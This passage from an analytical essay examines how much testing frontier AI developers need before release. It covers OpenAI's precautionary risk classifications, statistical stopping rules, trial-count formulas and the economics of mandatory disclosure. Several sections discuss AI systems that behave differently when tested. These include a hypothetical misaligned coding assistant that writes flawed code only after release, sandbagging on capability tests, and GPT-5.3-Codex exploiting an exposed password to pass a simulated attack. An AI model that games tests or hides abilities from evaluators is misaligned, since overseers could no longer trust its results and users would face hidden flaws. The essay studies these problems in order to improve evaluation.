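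The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it scored below the median expert at correcting published laboratory protocols. It was better at searching the scientific literature. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that SecureBio chose because they depended on such searches, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. Some of its mistakes could have delayed a semi-experienced person by months.

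An outside review, the blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, also found that the system performed similarly to models such as o3. The scores alone therefore do not fully explain why OpenAI classified this system, but not its predecessors, as High. The decision makes more sense if OpenAI thought the models were close enough to the threshold that it no longer wanted to risk assuming they were below it. One staff member said that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review.

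OpenAI still did a good deal of testing. The system card lists seven biology evaluations. OpenAI used some of them in deciding to classify the system as High, and others helped assess whether it had reached the next threshold, Critical. For instance, experts from Signature Science, a national security and life sciences company, tried to use the model to design new biological threats and did not rate any of the attempts as Critical. A precautionary classification determines which safeguards a model needs at one level, but the developer may still need tests to show that the model hasn't reached the next one.

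The next month, OpenAI classified the main reasoning model in its GPT-5 series as High in biology on the same precautionary grounds.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

Tests played a larger part in how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at that level removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws.

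OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test for each skill. A model had to pass all three tests to be rated High, but passing them did not prove that the rating was correct, because the tests were easier than real attacks. For example, nobody was actively defending the targets in the simulated networks.

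GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It solved 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability and activated the safeguards. It had left GPT-5.2-Codex below High because that model was not consistent enough. The test results therefore changed how OpenAI treated the model. As a precaution, OpenAI skipped only the final step of proving that the model could carry out real attacks.

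A very small difference may have mattered here. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI used for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap amounts to about three runs out of 102. The system card does not give the passing score, and OpenAI also considered other evidence, so it is unclear how much those three runs affected the decision. A test is most useful in this situation, when the model is close to the threshold and the decision is open, but this is also when chance can most easily change the result.

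Some outside evidence weighed against a High classification. Irregular, an AI security company, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. A developer that wanted to avoid the classification could have emphasized this result or commissioned more tests in the hope of similar ones. OpenAI instead accepted the burden of safeguards, which included monitoring conversations, sending some risky requests to a less capable model, and making people who often used the riskiest functions verify their identity.

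OpenAI was already treating its models as High in biology when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card lists four biology evaluations, compared with seven for ChatGPT agent. All four are question sets, and none involves outside experts probing the new model directly. This is what we would expect if precautionary classification reduces testing. Another explanation is that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, resembled its predecessors in biology, so there was less to look for.

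### When the developer bears the whole loss

The developer in the example loses 300 if its model is dangerous, but the victims of an attack could lose far more. Suppose the total harm is 3,000 and the developer must bear all of it. It might seem that the developer would then test more.

At a prior of 5%, plain release now has an expected payoff of −55 and safeguards still pay 70, so without a test the developer would choose safeguards. The probability of danger below which it prefers plain release has fallen from 7.5% to just under 1%. After a null result on the imperfect test, the probability of danger is still about 1.2%, so the developer keeps the safeguards. Neither result changes its decision, so the value of the test falls from 11.95 to zero.

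*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a general rule for cases like this. The greater the loss from deploying an unsafe model relative to the loss from delaying a safe one unnecessarily, the more evidence a null result must provide before the developer should deploy. In the example, the second loss comes from needless safeguards instead of a needless delay. The ratio of the two losses rises from about 12 to about 102 when the harm goes from 300 to 3,000. A null result would then have to cut the odds of danger to less than 19% of their previous level, but this test cuts them only to 22%.

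The value of the same test, at a prior of 5%, rises and then falls as the developer bears more of the harm:

| Developer's loss if the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain release | 0 |
| 300 | Plain release | 11.95 |
| 500 | Either | 19.95 |
| 1,000 | Safeguards | 14.95 |
| 3,000 | Safeguards | 0 |

A developer that bears none of the harm would release the model even if a test flagged a danger, while one that bears 3,000 would withhold it even after a null result. A regulator therefore should not assume that a developer that tests less is less concerned about harm.

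At a prior of 1%, however, raising the harm from 300 to 3,000 increases the test's value from zero to about 20.6. The quality of the test matters too. With a harm of 3,000 and a prior of 5%, a test with 90% sensitivity would be worth 10.3, and a perfect test would be worth 28.5, more than it would be worth with a harm of 300. So a developer that takes a large harm seriously may have no use for an ordinary test but a strong reason to pay for a much better one.

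The assumption that safeguards always work is also optimistic. Suppose that they fail for one dangerous model in ten, in which case the developer loses the full 3,000, and that the developer can also withhold the model and earn nothing. Without a test, it would still release the model with safeguards, for an expected payoff of about 55. If a test flags the model, the expected payoff of releasing it with safeguards falls to about −21, so the developer would do better to withhold it. The test can therefore change the decision again, and is worth about 2.8. Precautionary classification is thus a weaker substitute for testing when safeguards are unreliable and the possible harm is very large.

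### Reasons to test that the example leaves out

Tests can also help a developer design safeguards, not only choose between ready-made options as in the example. Someone writing a filter for dangerous biology questions needs to know which steps of making a weapon the model can help with, which detailed test results can show but a total score mostly can't. SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent, for example, showed that the model was particularly good at finding and combining information from obscure publications. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI worked out the ways severe cyber harm could occur and the steps at which the model could contribute, then used this to decide which requests the model should refuse and which accounts staff should review. So a developer that has already committed to safeguards can still have good reason to test.

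Tests also help a developer forecast. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took months of work, so a developer that starts building them only when a model crosses the threshold will probably have to delay the release. A result below the threshold can give it time to prepare. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, it judged that the model was below the High threshold in cybersecurity but expected models to cross it soon. When it released the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing the stronger protections when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. In the terms of the example, such a test does not affect the current release but makes safeguards an option for the next one.

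Testing can also improve later tests. In one of the simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex found a password that the designers had mistakenly left exposed in a system log, and used it to complete the task without the skill they wanted to measure. OpenAI fixed the flaw and reran the test. Without the first attempt, later models might have received credit for a skill they did not have.

Finally, test results inform people other than the developer. OpenAI published results on how GPT-5.3-Codex handles prohibited requests in conversation, partly to add to outsiders' understanding of frontier AI, even though it did not think those tests reflected the real risks of a coding model. Other developers can use published results to judge what their own models might do, and governments can use them to plan. Because most of these benefits go to others, a developer that considers only its own interests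 will tend to undervalue them. Precautionary classification can widen the gap between how useful results are to the developer and how useful they are to others. Once OpenAI had put safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, it had less need to know whether the model could automate a serious attack. A hospital or power company deciding how urgently to fix its software would still have wanted to know, since other developers might soon release models with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

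## How much evidence more testing buys

A developer that decides to test also has to decide when to stop. In the payoff example, a perfect test was worth $18.5 million to a developer with a 5% prior. Suppose that the developer has only an imperfect test but can run it as often as it likes. Each run catches a dangerous model 30% of the time, never flags a harmless one, and is independent of earlier runs. The chance that n runs all miss a dangerous model is 0.7^n, so in millions of dollars:

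value of n runs = 18.5 × (1 − 0.7^n)

The first run is worth 5.55 to the developer, the second 3.89, the third 2.72 and the fourth 1.90. If a run costs 2, including the delay, the developer should stop after three. Three null results lower the probability of danger from 5% to about 1.8%, and the developer accepts the remaining risk because a fourth run would cost more than it saves. This counts only the developer's own losses, and the benefit to the public might make the fourth run well worth its cost.

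### When to stop

The general rule is to keep testing as long as some further amount of testing would improve the release decision by more, on average, than it costs. A few runs can fail to justify their cost even when a larger number would. With a prior of 15%, for example, the developer would drop its default safeguards only if null results pushed the probability of danger below 7.5%. After two null results it is still about 8%, so neither one run nor two can change the decision. A developer that looked only one run ahead would therefore never start, even though six runs are worth about 19 and cost 12.

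Statisticians have studied stopping rules, which determine when to stop collecting data, since Abraham Wald's work on quality control in the 1940s. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote a program that stops a test once the score is precise enough. By default, the program stops when the 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true score with 97% probability, is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, the program would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

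Savings on this scale could make room for a lot of other testing. But the program stops when the score is precise, which may be too early or too late for the release decision. If the danger threshold is a score of 80%, a developer doesn't need to know whether its model scores 28% or 32%, but it would need a more precise score for a model close to 80%. A five-point interval is also too wide to distinguish a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts from one that succeeds once in 10,000. Pilditch partly allows for this by treating the interval as five times wider when the measured success rate is below 1%. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, although Pilditch checked the adjustment separately.

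### How many clean trials a release needs

In a preprint, Kaur, who works at the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, calculates how much a null result should reassure a developer. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, but developers can use it to turn their tolerance for risk into a number of trials.

Let p be the fraction of trials in which a dangerous model produces a harmful output. An acceptable model does so less often, in a fraction r × p, where r is between 0 and 1. A dangerous model gets through n independent trials without a harmful output with probability (1 − p)^n, and an acceptable model does so with probability (1 − rp)^n. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a null result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous:

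Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all, and a ratio of 0.1 would cut the odds of danger to a tenth.

How low the ratio must be depends on the stakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one needlessly. The developer should release only if the odds of danger after testing are at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds times Λ, so Λ must be no higher than the threshold

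τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

Solving for the number of trials gives

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)], or roughly −ln τ / [p × (1 − r)] when p is small.

Kaur's main example is a regulator that starts from even odds and considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, so τ is 0.01. Kaur sets r at 0.5, so the dangerous model produces harmful outputs twice as often as the acceptable one. The table compares this with the earlier payoff example in which the developer bears a loss of 3,000. In that example, L is about 102 and the prior is 5%.

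| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Clean trials needed in Kaur's example | Clean trials needed in the payoff example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 335 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 3,366 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 33,674 |

The algebra is correct, and Kaur's figures follow from it. When harmful outputs are ten times rarer, the developer needs about ten times as many clean trials. The lower prior reduces the number of trials needed by nearly two-thirds, but that number still grows about tenfold when harmful outputs are ten times rarer.

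The results depend heavily on r, which a developer would find hard to estimate. In Kaur's example, at a harm rate of 1%, a developer needs 459 trials if an acceptable model never produces harmful outputs, and about 4,560 if it produces them at 90% of the dangerous model's rate.

Kaur also keeps L at 100 however rare the harmful outputs are. This makes sense if a single harmful output could be catastrophic, or if an attacker can keep asking until the model produces one. But if the damage is proportional to the number of harmful outputs, a model with a harm rate of 0.01% does a hundredth of the damage of one with a rate of 1%. L then falls from 100 to 1, and a developer starting from even odds would need no clean trials. The figure of 92,097 is therefore relevant when testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not when testing for most rude or misleading answers.

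#### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these methods to eight widely used sets of safety questions, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items each. The chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

It takes fewer prompts to show that one model's harm rate is low. A model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 299 independent prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many prompts. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests.

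The audit uses only the size of each test set, and Kaur assumed the harm rates. The sets also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses requests it should answer, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. AdvBench mainly tests safeguards, since a model can pass by refusing. The audit is good evidence that common test sets are too small to rule out rare harmful outputs, but it provides little evidence about tests of ability such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

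Kaur recommends that developers report an upper bound on the harm rate. A developer that observed no harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts could say, with 95% confidence, that the rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. This is more informative than reporting only that there were no harmful outputs, and it requires no extra testing. In a preliminary review of nine documents published by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

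Kaur's claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure needs a qualification. In Kaur's example, with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and an acceptable one between two and three. A single harmful output is fewer than either would usually produce, so it also counts in the model's favor, as Kaur notes elsewhere. With 520 prompts, a single failure points to danger but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the harm rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

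### Better tests and bigger tests

The same formula works for expert red-teaming, where testers adapt their attacks to the model's responses. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between how often the method succeeds on dangerous models and on acceptable ones. Kaur gives an invented example in which a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to lower the odds as much if the dangerous model's harm rate were 0.1%.

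A campaign's failure is weak evidence that a model is acceptable if the campaign succeeds almost as often against acceptable models as against dangerous ones. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. According to a caption in the preprint, the evidence from these two kinds of campaign differs by two orders of magnitude, but Kaur's own figures give a difference of about fivefold per campaign, which is still enough to support the argument.

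Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each building on the last response, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester or a fresh start.

To use this method, a developer has to know how often its test detects the dangerous ability in models that have it. Kaur suggests running the test on a reference model known to have the ability. If the test usually finds nothing in that model, a null result on the new model means little. Estimating how often the test would flag an acceptable model is harder, because the developer first needs a model it knows is acceptable. Kaur says developers routinely build reference models with the ability but almost never report how well their tests detect it.

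#### Finding rare outputs with fewer samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure rare harmful outputs with less compute. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it produces harmful responses more often, and collect its responses. They weight each response by the probability that the original model would have produced it divided by the probability that the altered copy would. The weighted average estimates the original model's harm rate.

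This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model directly, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. If the same reduction applied to Kaur's example, the 92,097 trials would fall to between about 4,600 and 9,200. Kaur recognizes that better elicitation of rare harms could relax the limits in the preprint.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could use it only with the developer's help. It also relies on another AI model to judge which responses are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it on small, openly available models answering single requests, without the long reasoning or tool use that developers now test. They think the method can be extended to those settings but have not shown this.

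Developers can also extrapolate from the tests they have run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful behavior. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast behavior for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts could greatly reduce the testing a developer needs, provided that its test queries resemble those users will send.

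### Tracking danger from one model to the next

Developers also test to find out when a series of increasingly capable models crosses a danger threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by putting danger on a single scale. A "test sensitivity" function, r(y), gives the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y. The rate is high at levels where the developer has many good tests and zero at levels where it has none.

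The developer's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. The model assumes no false positives, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true level. It falls at or below a level x only if every test between x and the true level fails to detect anything. The probability of this is

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to the true level.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the integral is k times the distance between the two levels. The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. It is negative because the tests can only underestimate danger, although the paper calls it positive. Its size approaches 1/k as the true level rises.

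In one example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. When a model reaches level 6, tests with a sensitivity of 2 have an 86% chance of showing that it has crossed the threshold, compared with 39% for tests with a sensitivity of 0.5. The more sensitive tests underestimate the danger by about half a level on average, and the less sensitive ones by 1.9 levels. If danger rises by one level per period, the more sensitive tests detect the crossing 0.5 periods late on average, and the less sensitive ones about 1.55 periods late. These averages exclude crossings that the tests never detect, which make up 8% of crossings with the less sensitive tests.

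Increasing sensitivity also has diminishing returns, because each doubling halves the eventual bias. Raising sensitivity from 0.5 to 1 removes one level of underestimation, while raising it from 2 to 4 removes only a quarter of a level.

The levels of danger that the tests cover also matter. Suppose the developer has few tests for the most severe dangers, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The better tests then miss the crossing at level 5 about 9% of the time, and the worse ones 41%. If the threshold were 8, both would miss it 82% of the time, and adding tests below level 6 would not help. But a developer that tested only for severe dangers would have little warning as its models approached the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate how competition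 could reduce spending on new tests.

The EU code requires a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation but does not say how large it should be. In this mathematical model, a developer could add 1/k to its estimate, but nobody knows k for real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organizations that test AI models, and concluded that it would be difficult to infer the sensitivity function from them. Real tests also produce false positives, and a single scale can't represent an AI model that is very dangerous in cybersecurity but not at all in biology. The mathematical model is more useful for deciding what kind of test to add next than for calculating how dangerous an AI model is.

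### Where repetition stops helping

The calculation at the start of this section assumes that each run is independent. Suppose instead that half of all dangerous models have an ability that this kind of test can never find, and that each run has a 60% chance of catching any given model in the other half. The first run still catches 30% of dangerous models, but later runs add much less than they would if runs were independent.

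| Number of runs | Total value if runs are independent | Total value if half of dangerous models are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| 2 | 9.44 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 12.15 | 8.66 |
| 4 | 14.06 | 9.01 |

At a cost of 2 per run, the developer should now stop after two runs, because a third run of the old test would be worth only 0.89. However many null results the old test gives, the probability of danger never falls below about 2.6%. A new kind of test that caught 60% of the half the old test can't detect would be worth 5.55, as much as the first run.

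The developer can't tell which column of the table it is in from a string of null results on one model. To find out, it would need to know how its tests perform on other models that have the ability, or try a different method.

#### Similar prompts

Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse others like it. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

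Repeated responses to the same prompt raise a similar problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. We can therefore estimate how many prompts were risky but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

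Developers also learn little about how a model responds to differently worded requests by collecting more answers to the same prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Some of the new versions raised the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A developer with money for 10,000 more samples would probably learn more by spreading them over many wordings than by using them all on one.

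#### Weak elicitation

Repeating a test doesn't correct errors caused by testers lacking the right tools or prompts. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored low on software vulnerabilities with its first scaffolding. More attempts with that scaffolding would have measured the score more precisely, but the score would still have been misleading.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, but they also say that testers' failure to elicit a dangerous ability is stronger evidence when the concern is misuse. Testers then only have to be better at eliciting the model's abilities than the people who might attack with it; they don't have to find everything it could ever do. A developer can give its testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version that does not refuse or the chance to fine-tune the model. If these testers fail, an amateur with the released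 product will probably fail too.

This argument is weaker for a government with its own experts, whose abilities the developer may not know. It also fails if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then fine-tune the model. So a developer that relies on such a test may gain more from spending its next dollar on security than on more testing.

#### Models that can recognize a test

More testing may also add no evidence if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if every test produces secure code. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would deliberately insert security flaws. If a misaligned assistant inserted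 a flaw in 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, passing all 1,000 tests would cut the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

That conclusion depends on the assistant behaving the same way in tests and in real use. A misaligned assistant that can always distinguish tests from real use can write secure code in every test and insecure code after release. In that case, the odds stay at 50:50 whether the developer runs 1,000 tests or a million.

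Kovařík and colleagues also examine an assistant that can't tell tests from real tasks but knows that tests exist and adjusts its behavior accordingly. In their simplest version, it gains nothing from writing secure code and inserts flaws at whatever rate gets the most of them into real use. With 1,000 tests, that rate is about 1 task in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks. With 2,000 tests, the best rate halves, so the chance of passing is still about 37%, but the number of flaws falls to about five. In this case, more testing limits the damage from a misaligned assistant that passes but doesn't make the company more likely to catch one.

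The result is less encouraging if real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is not a test. A misaligned assistant may then do best by writing secure code unless it sees such a sign. An assistant that did this would pass every test, so more tests of the same kind would reveal nothing. More realistic tests wouldn't solve this unless they could also reproduce the signs.

These are simple models of an assistant that pursues a goal competently, and Kovařík and colleagues offer them as illustrations. Their coding-assistant example is also about what a model is inclined to do, while most dangerous-capability tests measure what it can do. Capability tests have a similar problem when a model recognizes a test and deliberately answers badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires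 examples of good answers, which testers won't have if no human has the ability.

Even then, successes still count. If a model that might be underperforming manages to exploit a software flaw, it has shown that it can.

### Harm rates and capabilities

A harm rate is how often a model produces a harmful output under particular conditions, and measuring a low rate takes many trials. A capability is something the model can do under at least some conditions, so one reproduced success can be enough to show that the model has it.

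Kaur tries to quantify this difference. If a test has a false-positive rate of ε, Kaur says, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, while a null result leaves them almost unchanged. These claims contradict each other. A success multiplies the odds by 1/ε only if the test nearly always succeeds on a capable model, and in that case a null result would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. A null result leaves the odds almost unchanged only if the test almost never succeeds on a capable model.

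The corrected version includes the test's sensitivity, s, as well as its false-positive rate, ε. A success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by s/ε, and a null result multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − ε). With a sensitivity of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a success raises the probability from 5% to 61%, while a null result lowers it only to 3.6%. If the testers reproduce the success and rule out shortcuts, so that the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the probability after a success rises to 94%. Kaur's main point therefore still holds, because a success can be strong evidence even when the test usually misses the capability.

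The check for shortcuts is important, as GPT-5.3-Codex's use of an exposed password in a simulated attack showed.

Once testers have confirmed a capability, repeating the same test is useful mainly for measuring how reliably the model succeeds. Even a low success rate may be dangerous if failed attempts do the attacker little harm and nobody notices them. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

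The developer will usually get more from testing its safeguards. This again means measuring a harm rate, and even a very low rate matters when a model has many users. For example, a model that refuses 99.99% of a million dangerous requests still answers 100 of them.

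## Why a duty to report results can reduce testing

A developer that must report its results may prefer not to run a test, because reporting a result that flags a danger could bring trouble from customers, regulators or courts. Economists first developed this argument for ordinary products. They started from the more hopeful idea that firms will publish their results even if no law requires it.

### Unraveling

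Unraveling happens when buyers treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst-placed firms disclose voluntarily. Golding (1982) describes the steps in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every firm knows the quality of its own product. If no firm discloses, buyers pay every firm a price that reflects the average quality, 0.5. Any firm above 0.5 would then gain by proving its quality. Once those firms disclose, the average among the silent firms drops to 0.25, so any firm above 0.25 would gain by disclosing too. The average then falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

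A law that made AI developers publish their results would be unnecessary if they behaved like this. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions behind unraveling, several of them strong. For example, disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from silence. Dranove and Jin also note that restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulators made them publish.

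Another assumption is that every firm knows its own quality. Golding drops it by allowing for inconclusive tests. Buyers can't distinguish a firm that has no result from one that is hiding a bad result, because a firm can say it never ran the test. If a share p of firms have no result, the others stay silent when their quality is below √p / (1 + √p). If a quarter of firms have no result, the cutoff is one third. Even if only 1% have no result, firms in the bottom 9% of quality can hide their results.

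### The paradox of mandatory disclosure

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied whether a seller would test at all. They found that a disclosure law has a paradoxical effect: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". The legal economists Polinsky and Shavell (2006) write in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that testing is free in this model.

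In an invented example, a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 40 if it is risky. Both are equally likely, and at first neither the seller nor the buyers know which it is. The seller can find out with a free test and can prove the result to buyers, but buyers can't see whether the seller ran the test.

Suppose first that disclosure is voluntary and that buyers pay a silent seller 70, the average value. The seller could test in secret, then publish a good result and sell for 100, or hide a bad result and still sell for 70. It would make 85 on average, and the buyers would be overpaying. Buyers who understand this will conclude that a silent seller has a bad result, because testing is free and any seller with a good result would publish it. They will pay a silent seller only 40, even if it hasn't tested, because it can't prove that it hasn't. That seller would get 70 on average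 by testing and publishing, so it does both.

Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish any result they have, and they obey. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay 70. Testing would also bring in 70 on average, so the seller gains nothing by it. Any small reason to avoid the test, such as a dislike of risk, is then enough to stop the seller from testing, and the law can leave buyers knowing less than they would without it.

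This depends on the authorities being able to catch a seller that hides a result. Otherwise, buyers would be suspicious of a silent seller under the law as well. It also depends on the seller being unable to prove that it hasn't tested, since a seller that could prove this would get 70 under either rule. Finally, the example assumes that the seller can only show the result to buyers and can't use it to make the product safer.

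### When testing costs money

Most tests are not free, so some firms will have an honest reason not to run them. In the published version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give each firm its own cost of testing. The model proceeds in this order:

1. Each firm knows what a test would cost it but not how harmful its product is. Buyers know only how likely each level of harm is.
2. The firm decides whether to test. A test reveals the harm exactly.
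3. A firm with a result publishes it if the law requires this, and otherwise chooses whether to publish.
4. Buyers rely on the published result or, if there is none, estimate the harm from the firm's silence.
5. The firm sets its price. People buy if the product is worth more to them than the price plus the harm they expect.

Let π(h) be the firm's profit when buyers expect harm h, and let s be the harm they expect from a silent firm when disclosure is voluntary. The value of a test to the firm is then

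mandatory disclosure: average of π(h) − π(average h)

voluntary disclosure: average of [π(h) − π(s)], counting only results where h is below s

Testing is worth more to a firm that may keep the result to itself than to one that must report it. The firm can hide a bad result, which earns it more than reporting would. Not testing also earns it less, because buyers suspect a firm with no reported result of hiding a bad one. This suspicion pushes firms with better results to disclose, but the unraveling stops partway because firms with bad results can pass for firms that found testing too expensive.

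In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, 90% of potential buyers value the product at 5 and 10% value it at 7, before subtracting harm. The harm has a 25% chance of being 4 and a 75% chance of being 6, so it averages 5.5. Production costs nothing. Testing would cost half of the firms 0.2 per potential buyer and the other half 1.

If firms must publish their results, an untested firm can sell only to the 10% of potential buyers who value the product at 7. It charges them 1.5 and earns 0.15 per potential buyer. A firm that tests can sell to everyone for 1 if it finds low harm, but only to the same 10%, also for 1, if it finds high harm. Before paying for the test, it earns an average of 0.325 per potential buyer, which is 0.175 more than the untested firm. Even the cheapest test costs more than 0.175, so no firm tests.

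If firms are allowed to withhold results, those with low testing costs run tests and publish only the good results. Buyers then expect a harm of 5.71 from a firm that publishes nothing, and that firm's profit falls to 0.129.

| Per potential buyer | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of an untested firm | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| Average profit of a tested firm, before the cost of the test | 0.325 | 0.346 |
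| Value of the test to the firm | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| Do firms that can test for 0.2 do so? | No | Yes |
| Social welfare | 0.150 | 0.163 |

Social welfare here is the value of the products to their buyers, minus harm and the cost of testing. The test adds 0.225 to welfare before its cost, so it is worth running at a cost of 0.2, but a firm that must publish the result captures too little of the benefit to run it. Hiding bad results does little damage in this example because people who value the product at 7 overpay for a harmful one but would have bought it anyway at a lower price.

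Polinsky and Shavell also give an example in which mandatory disclosure is better. If the probability of low harm is 80%, firms with low testing costs test under either rule. Under voluntary disclosure, people who value the product at 5 unknowingly buy some products with a harm of 6. Welfare is 0.70 under voluntary disclosure and 0.79 under mandatory disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

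Less testing is sometimes better. In this second example, firms spend 0.2 on a test that adds only 0.18 to welfare. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell had already found that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to investigate what they trade, and that sellers should have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell attribute the difference between the two models, in their 2006 draft, to how much of a test's benefit sellers capture. In the earlier model sellers capture all of it, so they have the right incentive to test even when they must publish the results. In the later model they usually capture only part of it.

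*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when owners start out knowing more about their assets than buyers do, mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better. AI developers are in this position because they have watched the model's abilities grow during training. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if firms have their own suspicions about their products, buyers should expect above-average harm from the product of a firm that chooses not to test, even under mandatory disclosure.

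### The cost of reporting a flag

The earlier payoff example, in millions of dollars, can include a reporting requirement. With a 5% prior, the imperfect test is worth 11.95 to the developer because it improves the release decision. Suppose that the test costs 5, including any delay. It flags the model 13.5% of the time, counting false alarms. Let D be the further loss to the developer when it reports a flag, for instance through lost customers, lawsuits or closer attention from regulators. The developer tests only if

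11.95 − 5 − 0.135 × D > 0

which means that D must be below about 51.

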